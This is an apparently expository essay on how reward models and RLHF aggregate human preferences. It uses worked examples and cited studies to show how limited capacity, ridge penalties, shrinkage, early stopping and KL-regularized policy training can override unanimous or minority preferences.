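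Suppose a group cares only about tone, and the model's features contain no information about tone. The lowest possible error rate for that group is 50%, so serving everyone equally well (ρ = 1) would mean raising everybody else's error rate to 50% too. Richer features could lower that minimum, but more data could not.

However, the theorem does not explain the one-weight model's failure. Trained on health prompts alone, that model would learn a negative weight and reach 80% accuracy, as good as any larger model. Its minimum error for the subgroup is therefore 20%. The error rises to 80% when the model is trained on both kinds of prompt, because one weight has to serve both. The paper suggests that model-class limits might explain some disparities in large language models, but its argument is conditional and does not establish how large the effect is in real systems.

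### A linear reward can reverse a unanimous preference

If people chose the cautious response on every health prompt, the overall share of direct choices would still be 72%, and the one-weight model would still rank the direct response higher. So limited capacity can override a preference that everyone shares. This cannot happen with unlimited capacity, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda score.

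That failure is unsurprising, since no value of *w* suits these people. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found a stranger case, in which suitable weights exist and training misses them. They work in a setting they call linear social choice. Each response *c* has a fixed list of features *x*_c, and the reward is a weighted sum, *r*(*c*) = θᵀ*x*_c. This corresponds to training only the scalar head on a frozen language model. Each annotator also ranks responses by some weighted sum of the same features, so each annotator's ranking is one that the reward model could reproduce. The researchers then ask whether the learned ranking has two properties:

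- **Unanimity** (also called Pareto optimality): if every annotator prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- **Majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some choice of weights produces that ranking, training arrives at it.

They prove that minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss can violate both. The theorem covers any loss that is strictly convex, or convex and non-decreasing, provided that some input gives a lower loss than a tie. It holds even when the developer has every annotator's complete ranking.

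Their counterexample has two features and two groups. Two thirds of the annotators have the weights (1, 1), and one third have the weights (−1, 0). (The proof allows other proportions.)

1. Put response A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). The larger group gives them 3, 2 and 0 points, and the smaller group gives them −2, −1 and 0. The groups disagree about every pair.
2. Fit a linear reward to these comparisons. The best fit spaces the scores evenly, at about 0.94, 0.47 and 0, and the weights that produce those scores are (0.47, 0). The second feature has dropped out.
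3. Add a near-copy of each response. A′ and B′ have slightly less of the first feature, by an amount ε. C′ is at (−ε, 2ε). Both groups give C′ a score of ε and C a score of 0, so everyone prefers C′.
4. Apply the fitted weights to the new pair. C′ gets −0.47ε, which puts it below C.

Training on all six responses shifts the weights a little, but not enough to rank C′ above C if ε is small. Each comparison moves the weights along the difference between the two responses' features. C′ and C differ by only about 2.2ε, so comparing them barely moves the weights. A, B and C are at least 1 unit apart, so comparisons among them move the weights much more, in directions the groups disagree about. With ε = 0.01, the best weights are about (0.46, 0.02), and C still ranks above C′. With ε = 0.1, they are about (0.34, 0.28), and C′ correctly ranks above C.

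Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that the published proof contains a slip, which they say can be corrected. The position of C′ above works for the Bradley-Terry loss.

The same example violates majority consistency. The larger group's ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the weights (1, 1) produce that ranking, but training leads to a different one. This second failure is weaker evidence about the effects of limited capacity, because it also occurred with unlimited capacity in the 55/45 example.

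Ge and colleagues prove that training on majority labels restores majority consistency but not unanimity. In a linear model, no method that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee it. Their proof uses four features. Eight responses each have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the rest, and a ninth has 1/5 on all four. The ninth response's score is a fifth of the sum of the weights, which is always less than the largest weight in absolute value, so one of the eight must outrank it. For each of the eight, they construct five annotators who all prefer the ninth response to that one. The majority verdicts are the same in all eight cases, so a method that uses only those verdicts cannot identify which response to rank below the ninth.

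Ge and colleagues find a rule with both properties. It fills the ranking from the top. The candidates for each position are the responses that some choice of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and the rule picks the one that wins the most majority contests. Applying the rule requires knowing which preferences are unanimous, and the researchers present it as a theoretical benchmark rather than a competitor to existing training methods.

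### Larger model classes and better-spread data

If a linear reward is too simple, the obvious fix is a nonlinear one. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) tested this fix mathematically in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. In their model, the "voters" are written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each of which ranks the responses. Unanimity is a more practical requirement here, because two or three principles will agree far more often than thousands of people will.

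Their first theorem covers rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree *k*. Call the two features helpfulness and harmlessness. One principle, with two thirds of the weight, ranks by helpfulness alone, and the other ranks by harmlessness alone. The responses lie on *k* parallel lines, arranged so that as helpfulness rises, harmlessness falls faster. The function

$$r = -(\text{helpfulness}) - (\text{harmlessness})$$

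then rises with helpfulness across these responses, and their positions are chosen so that it gives exactly the scores that minimize the loss. With *k* + 1 responses on each line, no other polynomial of degree *k* or less gives those scores. Then add a near-copy of one response that is slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless. Both principles favour the copy, and the fitted reward ranks it lower. The data contained no pair that separated the two features, so nothing corrected the sign on harmlessness.

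A second theorem shows that unanimity also fails for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2, with ReLU activation and a suitable bound on the size of the parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed architecture.

A larger reward class can help when the set of responses is fixed, so Nasipuri and colleagues go too far when they summarize this work as showing that it does not. Each theorem fixes the model class first and then constructs responses for which that class fails. The polynomial construction uses *k*(*k* + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. A polynomial of degree 111 could give each of those 112 responses its own score, which would restore unanimity. The network construction uses 27 responses for a width of 2 and about 1.5 million for a width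 of 100. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but the number of responses in these constructions grows quickly with the size of the model.

Better data can also make the learned reward respect unanimous preferences again. Hollender and Kraiczy return to linear rewards and assume that the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly over all directions. If at least two annotators have different priorities, minimizing the loss then respects every unanimous preference, including ones about pairs that never appeared in training. With such data, each annotator's loss depends only on the length of the learned weight vector θ and its angle to that annotator's own weights. If θ ranked a unanimously preferred direction wrongly, turning it towards that direction without changing its length could reduce its angle to every annotator's weights. This would lower everyone's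 loss, so θ could not have been the minimum.

If the differences are evenly spread in direction but unequal in length, the Bradley-Terry loss can still violate unanimity. A developer can equalize the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. Spreading the directions evenly is much harder because real responses are unlikely to differ equally along all of several hundred features. It may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

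Majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If two groups have different weights, majority consistency requires the reward to match the larger group's weights exactly, and to switch to the other group's weights as soon as that group passes 50%. Minimizing the loss produces weights between the two, which serves the smaller group better. Unanimity protects a minority only where everybody else agrees with it.

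### Measuring the missing capacity

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features as given and measure how far a linear reward falls short. They give each response *c* its own correction *e*_c, called slack:

$$r(c) = \theta^{\top}x_c + e_c .$$

Their method finds the smallest total slack, Σ|*e*_c|, that lets the reward function satisfy every unanimous preference and almost every majority preference by at least a fixed margin η, leaving out some majority preferences where they form a cycle. Each weight must stay between −1 and 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights could make a tiny gap meet the margin.

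Suppose the only feature is length, and three responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank the longest or the shortest first, but never the medium one. If people prefer medium, then long, then short, a length weight of 1 gives the scores 0, 1 and 2, and the medium response needs a slack of just over 1 to rank first.

Positive slack may mean only that the best linear reward separates some pair by less than η, so it does not prove that no linear reward can satisfy the preferences. The paper also gives an exact test, which subtracts the rejected response's features from the preferred response's for each required preference. A linear reward can satisfy all the preferences unless some combination of these differences, with non-negative coefficients that are not all zero, sums to zero. In the length example, the difference is +1 for medium over short and −1 for medium over long.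 These sum to zero, so no weight on length can satisfy both preferences.

The researchers then turned to the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. In each trial they drew 500 questions, with 2,000 statements in all, and represented each question and statement by 768 features from a frozen text encoder. They counted how many preferences the linear part of each fitted reward reversed, ignoring the slack:

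| Fitting method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry loss | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus a penalty for reversals | 0.44% | 1.72% |

All three methods used the same features and the same kind of linear reward. Since some set of weights gets more than 98% of these preferences right, a lack of capacity explains very little of the 22.71%. Most of it must come from the Bradley-Terry loss, which responds to the margin of each vote. A 3–2 split therefore has little influence on that loss, whereas the other methods treat it as a firm requirement. Averaging alone also reverses some majority preferences but not unanimous ones, so the 2.24% is more informative. It shows that the failure in Ge and colleagues' theorem can occur with ordinary text features and real people, though not often.

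The percentages measure fit to the data used for fitting, so they don't show which method would do better on new questions. Matching nearly every 3–2 vote among five people could easily mean fitting noise. The experiment also had many features for the number of questions. Each question's four statements have three independent score differences, so 768 features would normally be enough to match any rankings on up to 256 questions, and the experiment used about twice that many questions. A reward model in practice faces many thousands of prompts, but it usually has more features too, and training can change them.

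### Which preferences lose

In the counterexamples, everyone holds the preference that the simple reward model fails to capture. The model fails because the two responses have similar features, so these cases don't show that simple reward models favour majorities.

The one-weight model shows how the different influences combine. Let kind *i* of prompt supply a share *s*ᵢ of the comparisons, let *q*ᵢ be the proportion of choices that go to the more direct response, and let Δᵢ be how much the two responses differ in directness. The best weight has the same sign as

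$$\sum_i s_i\,\big(q_i - \tfrac12\big)\,\Delta_i .$$

A preference has more influence on the model when it is common, when it is consistent, and when the responses being compared have very different features. In the health example the differences were equal, so the 90% won. If the two responses to a health prompt differed more than nine times as much in directness as the two responses to an ordinary prompt, the model would learn the health preference and rank 90% of comparisons against the prevailing choice. A small group's preference can therefore override a majority's if it involves a large difference in features, such as a different language, and the majority's involves a subtle one.

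Something like this happens in trained neural networks. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, studied reward models built on language models with about 2 and 3 billion parameters. For the scalar head, the size of the Bradley-Terry update from one comparison is exactly

$$\big(1 - \sigma(\text{gap})\big)\cdot\|\phi(x,y^{+}) - \phi(x,y^{-})\|,$$

that is, the prediction error multiplied by the distance between the two responses' features. The researchers bound the update to the rest of the network in a similar way. When they grouped comparisons with nearly equal prediction errors, the updates still grew steadily with distance.

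They also looked at RewardBench, a benchmark that sorts comparisons by type. Reasoning comparisons, such as a correct program against one with a single bug, had the smallest distances and the smallest updates. Safety comparisons, where one response refuses and the other complies, had much larger distances. Nobody prefers the buggy program, so this preference is also weakly learned without being a minority one. Dividing each comparison's weight in the loss by its distance raised accuracy on the reasoning category by more than 5% in some settings. The gain is evidence that the small updates had affected what the models learned, though the experiment did not compare groups of people.

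Even the tiny gaps in the counterexamples can matter. Where C wrongly beats C′ with ε = 0.01, their scores differ by only 0.004, but such similar responses are not necessarily interchangeable. For example, two programs that differ by one character can have nearly the same features even when only one of them runs.

The worked example at the start of this section is probably too pessimistic for a large reward model whose features are trained along with its head. The difference between a health question and a programming question is prominent in any modern language model's features, and combining it with directness takes very little capacity. A reward model is more likely to fail to express a rarer preference when its features are frozen, when it is small, or when the preference depends on a fine distinction. The worst-case theorems don't establish how often this happens, because they prove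 that a bad dataset exists for each model class but not that real data resemble it.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* argues that richer features can also increase a reward model's avoidable loss. It splits this loss into two parts. The part caused by responses that the features fail to distinguish shrinks as the features become richer. The part caused by preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as majority cycles, tends to grow because richer features reveal more of them. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot responses, the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

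The two parts do behave that way, but their sum should not rise for the best possible reward. The theory assumes that the larger set of features includes the smaller one, so the model can produce the same scores without using the added features. A higher total in an experiment therefore points to a problem in how the reward was fitted, such as overfitting or incomplete training. The paper's own example is a three-way cycle of two-to-one majorities, like the earlier one. With coarse features that merge two of the responses, the lowest possible loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. It is still ln 2 with features that distinguish all three, because the best fit is a three-way tie.

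## How regularization shrinks preferences that are rarely observed

A reward model with enough capacity to represent the health exception can still fail to learn it, because developers usually add a penalty on large weights. The most common form, the ridge penalty, is proportional to the squared weights. It keeps scores from growing without limit, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) confirms in training. But it can also reverse the ranking for a rare preference while barely affecting a common one.

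### How large a minority has to be

As before, people choose the direct response 80% of the time on ordinary prompts and the cautious one 80% of the time on health prompts. Suppose the model has already learned the majority's preference, so it scores the direct response ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 higher than the cautious one. The model can add a correction *v* to this gap, but only on health prompts. Fitting the health prompts perfectly requires *v* = −2.77, which makes the gap −1.386.

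Now add the penalty (λ/2)*v*² to the average loss. If health prompts supply a share *s* of the comparisons, training minimizes

$$J(v) = s\big[-0.2\log\sigma(1.386+v) - 0.8\log\sigma(-1.386-v)\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}v^2 .$$

At the minimum the slope is zero:

$$s\,\big[\sigma(1.386+v) - 0.2\big] + \lambda v = 0 .$$

The first term is the pressure from the data, and it shrinks with the minority's share. The second is the resistance from the penalty, which doesn't. The ranking changes at *v* = −1.386, where the gap is zero and σ is 0.5. At that point the data push with a force of 0.3*s* and the penalty resists with 1.386λ, so the cautious response ranks first only if

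$$s > \frac{1.386\,\lambda}{0.3} \approx 4.62\,\lambda .$$

With λ = 0.05, health prompts must supply more than 23% of the data. If they supply 10%, the equation simplifies to *v* = −2[σ(1.386 + *v*) − 0.2], and its solution is *v* ≈ −0.86. The model then predicts that 63% of people will choose the direct response to a health question, when only 20% do. Other shares, with the same λ, give:

| Health share of the data | Correction *v* | Predicted choice of the direct response | Accuracy on health prompts |
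|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.12 | 78% | 20% |
| 10% | −0.86 | 63% | 20% |
| 20% | −1.29 | 52% | 20% |
| 30% | −1.55 | 46% | 80% |
| 50% | −1.85 | 39% | 80% |

The correction grows smoothly, but accuracy jumps when the ranking flips. A less consistent preference needs more data. The threshold would fall to 14% if people chose the cautious response on every health prompt, but it would be 69%, which no minority could reach, if they chose it only 60% of the time.

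The value 0.05 is only an illustration. The threshold is proportional to λ, so a penalty fifty times weaker would lower the threshold to about half a percent.

### What the penalty pulls towards

This result depends on how the model represents the exception. The penalty pulls *v* towards zero, and when *v* is zero the model applies the majority's preference to health prompts. If the model instead had a separate directness weight for health prompts, the penalty would pull that weight towards zero, and a zero weight would mean a tie. With a 10% share and λ = 0.05, the gap would be −0.40, which is too small but has the right sign, and no value of λ would reverse the sign.

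Regularization also doesn't erase the rare preference in the previous section's two-term model if *w* and *v* are penalized equally. The sum *w*² + *v*² equals half of (*w* + *v*)² + (*w* − *v*)², so the penalty shrinks the preference on each kind of prompt separately towards a tie. A penalty therefore erases a rare preference only when the model's default on the rare prompts comes from the majority. This seems likely in a network that learns a general preference for directness and needs extra weights for exceptions, but it is an assumption about the network.

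Holding the majority's gap fixed also exaggerates the effect. If the penalty applies to the majority's weight too, that weight shrinks and leaves less to correct, so the threshold at λ = 0.05 drops from 23% to about 14%.

The scale of the features matters even more. If the feature that identifies health prompts has the value 3 instead of 1, a weight a third as large produces the same correction at a ninth of the penalty, and the threshold falls from 23% to 2.6%. The more prominent a distinction is in the network's features, the smaller the penalty for learning it.

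### When more data helps

The threshold of 4.62λ applies to the minority's share of the data, so collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't correct the mistake. With λ = 0.05 and a 10% share, the model makes the same mistake after a million comparisons as after a thousand. Adding a penalty with a fixed weight λ to the average loss is equivalent to adding the same penalty for each example, so the total penalty grows in proportion to the amount of data.

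More data does help if the total penalty stays fixed. Suppose training minimizes the summed loss plus (Λ/2)*v*². Dividing by the number of comparisons *n* gives λ = Λ/*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows. The cautious response ranks first once the number of health comparisons passes 4.62Λ, or 231 when Λ = 50. If 10% of comparisons are about health, a dataset of 1,000 has only 100 of them, which is too few. A dataset of 10,000 has 1,000, which is enough, and the model's predicted share for the direct response drops to 31%.

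Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the most probable scores under a Bayesian prior on those scores are also a regularized fit. The prior enters the calculation once, however many comparisons follow. Weight decay with a constant coefficient normally behaves more like a penalty added for each example, because training uses the average loss of each batch.

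Strong enough regularization can stop an image classifier from telling rare classes apart. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (Hong and Ling, 2023) analyses a simplified network that can give each image any features, with penalties on both the features and the final layer's weights. Some classes have many images and others have *n*_B each, out of *N* images in total. Hong and Ling prove that once the combined penalty strength exceeds √*n*_B/*N*, the network makes the same prediction for all the small classes. They then trained a standard image network, ResNet18, on five classes of 500 images and five of 100. The small classes merged at a combined penalty strength of 0.0033, the threshold given by the formula.

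Hong and Ling also show that if the penalty strength times *N* stays constant and low enough, the effect of imbalance fades as the dataset grows, but slowly, in proportion to 1/log *N*. If the penalty strength itself stays constant, more images make the problem worse. Quadrupling the number of images in every class halves the threshold, because the penalty includes a separate term for each image's features.

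*Imbalance Trouble* (2022) confirms that the strength of the penalty matters. With weight decay around 0.005, the small classes merged when the large ones were about 100 times bigger. With a tenth of that decay, they merged only when the ratio exceeded 1,000. In the paper's theory, they never merge without regularization, whatever the ratio. The classes were kinds of image, not preferences, and merging two classes is different from ranking responses against a group's wishes. But the results show that an ordinary penalty can remove a distinction that a real network has ample capacity to represent.

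### Partial pooling

Statisticians shrink small groups towards the majority on purpose. In a hierarchical model, each group has its own value, and the values come from a common distribution. An estimate for one group then combines its own data with the average of all groups, a practice known as partial pooling or shrinkage. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, review the method for economists. If θ̂_j is the estimate from group *j*'s own data and μ is the common mean, the pooled estimate is

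$$\mu + b_j(\hat\theta_j - \mu), \qquad b_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j},$$

where τ² is the variance of the true values across groups and *V*_j is the noise variance of the group's own estimate. A small group has a large *V*_j and therefore a small *b*_j, so its estimate moves most of the way to the mean.

Shrinkage lowers the average error because extreme estimates from small samples are often flukes. Hull and Kolesár estimated how much schools in a North Carolina district raised their pupils' test scores, and calculated that shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by 24% for elementary schools and 55% for middle schools.

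The cost falls on groups that really are unusual. Suppose group *j* lies a distance *D* from the mean. Shrinkage reduces the noise variance from *V*_j to *b*_j²*V*_j, but it adds a squared bias of (1 − *b*_j)²*D*². The group is worse off when the added bias exceeds the saving, which happens exactly when

$$\frac{|D|}{\tau} > \sqrt{2 + \frac{V_j}{\tau^2}} .$$

For example, if *V*_j is four times τ², then *b*_j is 0.2. For a group three standard deviations from the mean, the estimate is on average only 0.6 standard deviations from the mean, and the expected squared error rises from 4τ² to 5.9τ². For a group at the mean, the expected squared error falls from 4τ² to 0.16τ².

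*The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes the classic example of shrinkage, an attempt to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 at-bats. Shrinking every average towards the overall mean of 0.265 cut the total squared error by more than two thirds. Thurman Munson's estimate rose from 0.178 to 0.247, much closer to the 0.316 he went on to hit. Roberto Clemente's fell from 0.400 to 0.294, but he hit 0.346, so shrinkage replaced an overestimate with an underestimate almost as large. Fans already knew that Clemente was exceptional, and Efron calls this kind of mistake the Clemente problem.

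*Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) traces one remedy for this shrinkage to Bradley Efron and Carl Morris, whose 1972 "limited translation" estimators restrict how far shrinkage can move any single estimate. In *Individual Shrinkage for Random Effects* (2023), Giacomini, Lee and Sarpietro call the usual methods a "tyranny of the majority" and use each person's own history to calculate how much to shrink that person's estimate.

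The ridge penalty on *v* is a form of partial pooling, with the majority's gap in place of the common mean. A total penalty of Λ is equivalent to assuming that corrections have a standard deviation of 1/√Λ. For Λ = 50 that is 0.14, and the health prompts need a correction about twenty times as large. Statisticians who use partial pooling typically estimate τ² from the data, so they shrink less when groups differ a lot. A reward model's developer usually applies one λ to a very large number of weights and judges that λ by average performance. If most of those weights would otherwise fit noise, the λ that works best on average can be far too strong for the few weights that carry a rare preference.

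Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied partial pooling to a reward model's scores, using ratings from 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset. People use a 0–100 scale differently, so the method fits a slope and an offset for each person to convert the model's score into that person's rating, then shrinks both towards the population's values. Its predictions were more accurate than the unshrunk personal fits for 77.3% of people. Raj warns that shrinkage is strongest for people with few ratings, who may come disproportionately from underrepresented groups, and recommends a separate check on minority raters. But a positive slope never changes which response scores higher, so this experiment cannot show whether shrinkage erases anyone's preferences.

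### The norm as a limited budget

Limiting the size of a reward model's weights can make its ranking contradict the preferences of the only person it learns from. Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example with two features and one voter, whose weights are (ε, 1) with ε between 0 and 1. The responses are A at (1, 0), B at (0, 0) and C at (−δ, δ), where δ is very small. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the voter values A at 0.5, C at 0.005 and B at 0, and so ranks them A, C, B.

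Now fit a linear reward with weights (θ₁, θ₂), but require the weight vector to have length 1:

1. A beats B by θ₁, and it beats C by nearly the same amount. Both comparisons favour making θ₁ as large as possible.
2. C beats B by δ(θ₂ − θ₁). Ranking C first requires θ₂ > θ₁, but because δ is tiny, this comparison hardly affects the loss.
3. The best weights are about (1.00, 0.004). C scores about −0.01 and B scores 0, so the model reverses the voter's preference.

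Setting θ₂ equal to θ₁ is the smallest change that would stop B from ranking above C. It would lower the loss on that pair by 0.005 but raise the loss on the other two by about 0.18. The model can express the correct order, since the voter's own weights produce it when scaled to length 1. Raising the limit on the weight vector's length above about 7.5 also fixes the ranking, because the comparisons with A then have so little loss left to remove that the best fit ranks C above B.

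Hollender and Kraiczy interpret the length limit as a finite "budget". As in the one-weight model, frequent comparisons and large feature differences most influence how training allocates it, so a rare preference about similar responses is at a disadvantage on both counts. They argue that disagreement can impose a similar limit without an explicit penalty. When two voters disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction greatly increases the loss for one of them, so training keeps the weights small. This helps explain the earlier counterexample, in which two groups' disputes over A, B and C led the model to reverse a preference that everyone shared.

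### Early stopping and label smoothing

Early stopping can have the same effect as a penalty. If the correction model is trained without a penalty and *v* starts at zero, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes *v* by −η*s*[σ(1.386 + *v*) − 0.2], so the speed of learning is proportional to the minority's share, *s*. The ranking flips after roughly 3.13/(η*s*) steps. With η = 0.1, this takes about 313 steps when health prompts are 10% of the data and 3,130 when they are 1%.

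The usual stopping rule is based on the average loss on held-out data. As the previous section showed, learning a rare preference barely lowers that average. If other weights have begun to fit noise, they can raise the average by more than this, and training ends before the ranking flips. The step counts apply to plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each weight's updates by the size of its recent gradients, which should speed up the learning of rare preferences relative to common ones.

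This case against early stopping is an inference from how training works, not a measurement of minority preferences. Particle physicists face a similar problem when they train networks to find small anomalies in large datasets. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains that early stopping and weight decay keep a network from fitting random fluctuations, but that regularization sometimes reduces sensitivity to very localized signals. The best regularization strength depends on the signal, which physicists don't know in advance, just as a developer may not know which minority preferences exist.

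Label smoothing, which replaces the certain label "this response won" with a softer one, is less of a threat. *RRPO* (2025) uses it to correct overconfidence in a reward model for emotional speech and gives the standard formula. With two options, the chosen response gets a label of 1 − ε/2 and the rejected one gets ε/2. If 80% of people prefer a response, the model's target becomes 0.8(1 − ε) + ε/2, or 77% when ε is 0.1. The target moves towards 50% but never crosses it, and it moves equally far for common and rare preferences. In the ridge example, smoothing the labels even lowers the minority's threshold slightly, from 4.62λ to 4.47λ, because the majority's gap shrinks too.

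*GRAM* (2025) shows that label smoothing in its reward model amounts to the Bradley-Terry loss plus a regularization term. Smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% in one evaluation and from 82.1% to 83.6% in another. These are overall figures that don't measure minority preferences separately, so the claim that label smoothing spares those preferences also depends on the algebra.

### When weaker regularization makes things worse

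Penalties can erase rare preferences, but they also reduce the effect of noise, which is greatest for small groups because they have the least data. Suppose each person chooses the direct response 60% of the time on some kind of prompt, and a reward model learns a separate correction for each person from five comparisons. Without a penalty, the model would rank the responses wrongly for 32% of people by chance. A sensible penalty would leave most of those people with the majority's ranking, which is correct for them because they also prefer the direct response.

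*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives an exact condition for the extreme case of ignoring a group's own data and using the common value. This reduces the group's expected squared error when the squared distance between the group's true value and the common value is less than the noise variance of the group's own estimate. If a group's true score gap is 0.3 below the majority's 1.386, the common gap is the more accurate estimate until the group has supplied roughly 60 comparisons. The health prompts differ from the majority by 2.77, so for them the common gap is less accurate after only a handful of comparisons.

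Experiments with small groups show the benefits of pooling. *To Pool or Not To Pool* (2024) compared one model trained on three groups with a separate model for each. The pooled model almost always had lower test error on the two minority groups, although the data were artificial and designed so that pooling would help. Raj found that unshrunk personal fits needed 20 ratings per person to match a single fit for everybody, while shrunk fits beat it with 5 or more. With around 3 ratings per person, even the shrunk fits did worse than the single fit.

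Similar problems appear in models that learn a reward function for each person. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested LoRe, an existing method, with its penalty switched off. It reached 99.5% accuracy on its training comparisons but only 61% on new ones, below the 64% of the reward model it started from. Their own method, which penalizes large weights, reached 72.5% in training and 67% on new comparisons. The two methods differ in other ways, but LoRe's 38-point gap between training and test accuracy is a clear sign that it fit noise. Adapting their own model to new users from five comparisons each gave accuracy 1.2 points lower than using the shared reward alone. Weakening the penalty on personal differences, even to zero, did not produce a reliable gain.

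A developer can give the minority more weight in the loss instead of reducing the penalty. In the ridge example, counting each health comparison three times raises their effective share from 10% to 25%, just enough to flip the ranking at λ = 0.05. But this also triples the influence of any mistakes in those comparisons. *STaR-DRO* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts weight towards the groups a model performs worst on, and recommends treating weight decay as part of that method. Stronger decay often works better when there are many groups with little data each, because it limits how far the model can respond to a few heavily weighted examples.

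## How policy training widens a small reward gap

In the earlier 80/20 case, a reward model with ample capacity and no distorting penalty scores response A 1.39 higher than response B. That gap correctly predicts that 80% of people will choose A, but a chatbot trained on those scores can still give A to practically everyone.

### From a reward gap to a share of responses

Write π(*y*|*x*) for the probability that the chatbot answers prompt *x* with response *y*, and π_ref for the same probability in the starting model. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

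$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart. The best policy follows in three steps:

1. Combine the two terms into one average:
$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$
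2. Let *Z*(*x*) be the sum of π_ref(*y*|*x*)e^{r(x,y)/β} over all responses. Dividing by *Z*(*x*) turns the denominator into a probability distribution, π\*, and the objective becomes −β KL(π‖π\*) + β log *Z*(*x*).
3. The second term doesn't depend on π, and the first is largest when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore
$$\pi^{*}(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

For two responses, training therefore multiplies the starting odds by e^{gap/β}. A gap of 1.39 is ln 4, so the factor is 4^{1/β}. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, β = 1 produces odds of 4 to 1, the same split as among people. With β = 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and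 0.1.

| People who prefer A | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

All these figures assume that the policy starts with equal probabilities for the responses being compared and that training reaches the optimum, which may not happen in practice. They also depend on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

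### The starting model's bias

Choosing β = 1 solves the problem only if the starting model gives both responses equally often. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that the KL penalty otherwise carries the starting model's bias into the finished chatbot, even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. If 80% of people prefer A to B, but the starting model gives A only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 raises A to only 4%. If A starts at 99%, it ends at 99.7%. If the starting model never gives a response, the finished chatbot won't either, whatever the response's score. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the chatbot virtually disregards minority preferences.

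Adjusting β is not a general remedy. When A starts at 1%, a β of about 0.23 produces the right 80%, but the same value would be wrong for a prompt with different starting odds. When A starts above 80%, no value works, because training only raises the odds of the higher-scoring response. Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing the KL divergence with other *f*-divergences leaves the bias in place. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that, in common settings, the optimum tends to be concentrated, even when correct answers all earn the same reward. Equal rewards leave the starting odds unchanged, so a good answer that the starting model rarely gives remains rare.

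To see how uneven real starting models are, Xiao and colleagues drew two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and two from the smaller OPT-1.3B. The starting model often gave one response an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more moderate. The researchers suspect that length is part of the reason. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability of about one half, a response ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less probable. The result is hard to apply to minority views because a view can be expressed in many different texts, and the odds between two particular texts don't show how often the chatbot expresses each view.

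### Matching the reward model's proportions

Xiao and colleagues then look for a regularizer that would make the chatbot's proportions equal the reward model's predicted choices. They write the regularizer as an unknown function *R*(π), require the optimum to be e^{r(x,y)} divided by its sum over all responses, and obtain the differential equation

$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0.$$

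Its solution is *R*(π) = −log π, plus terms that don't affect the optimum. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \log \pi(y|x)\big].$$

The average of −log π is the entropy, which is higher when responses are more varied. The starting model no longer appears in the formula, so in the 80/20 case the trained model gives A 80% of the time, whichever model it started from. This is called preference matching.

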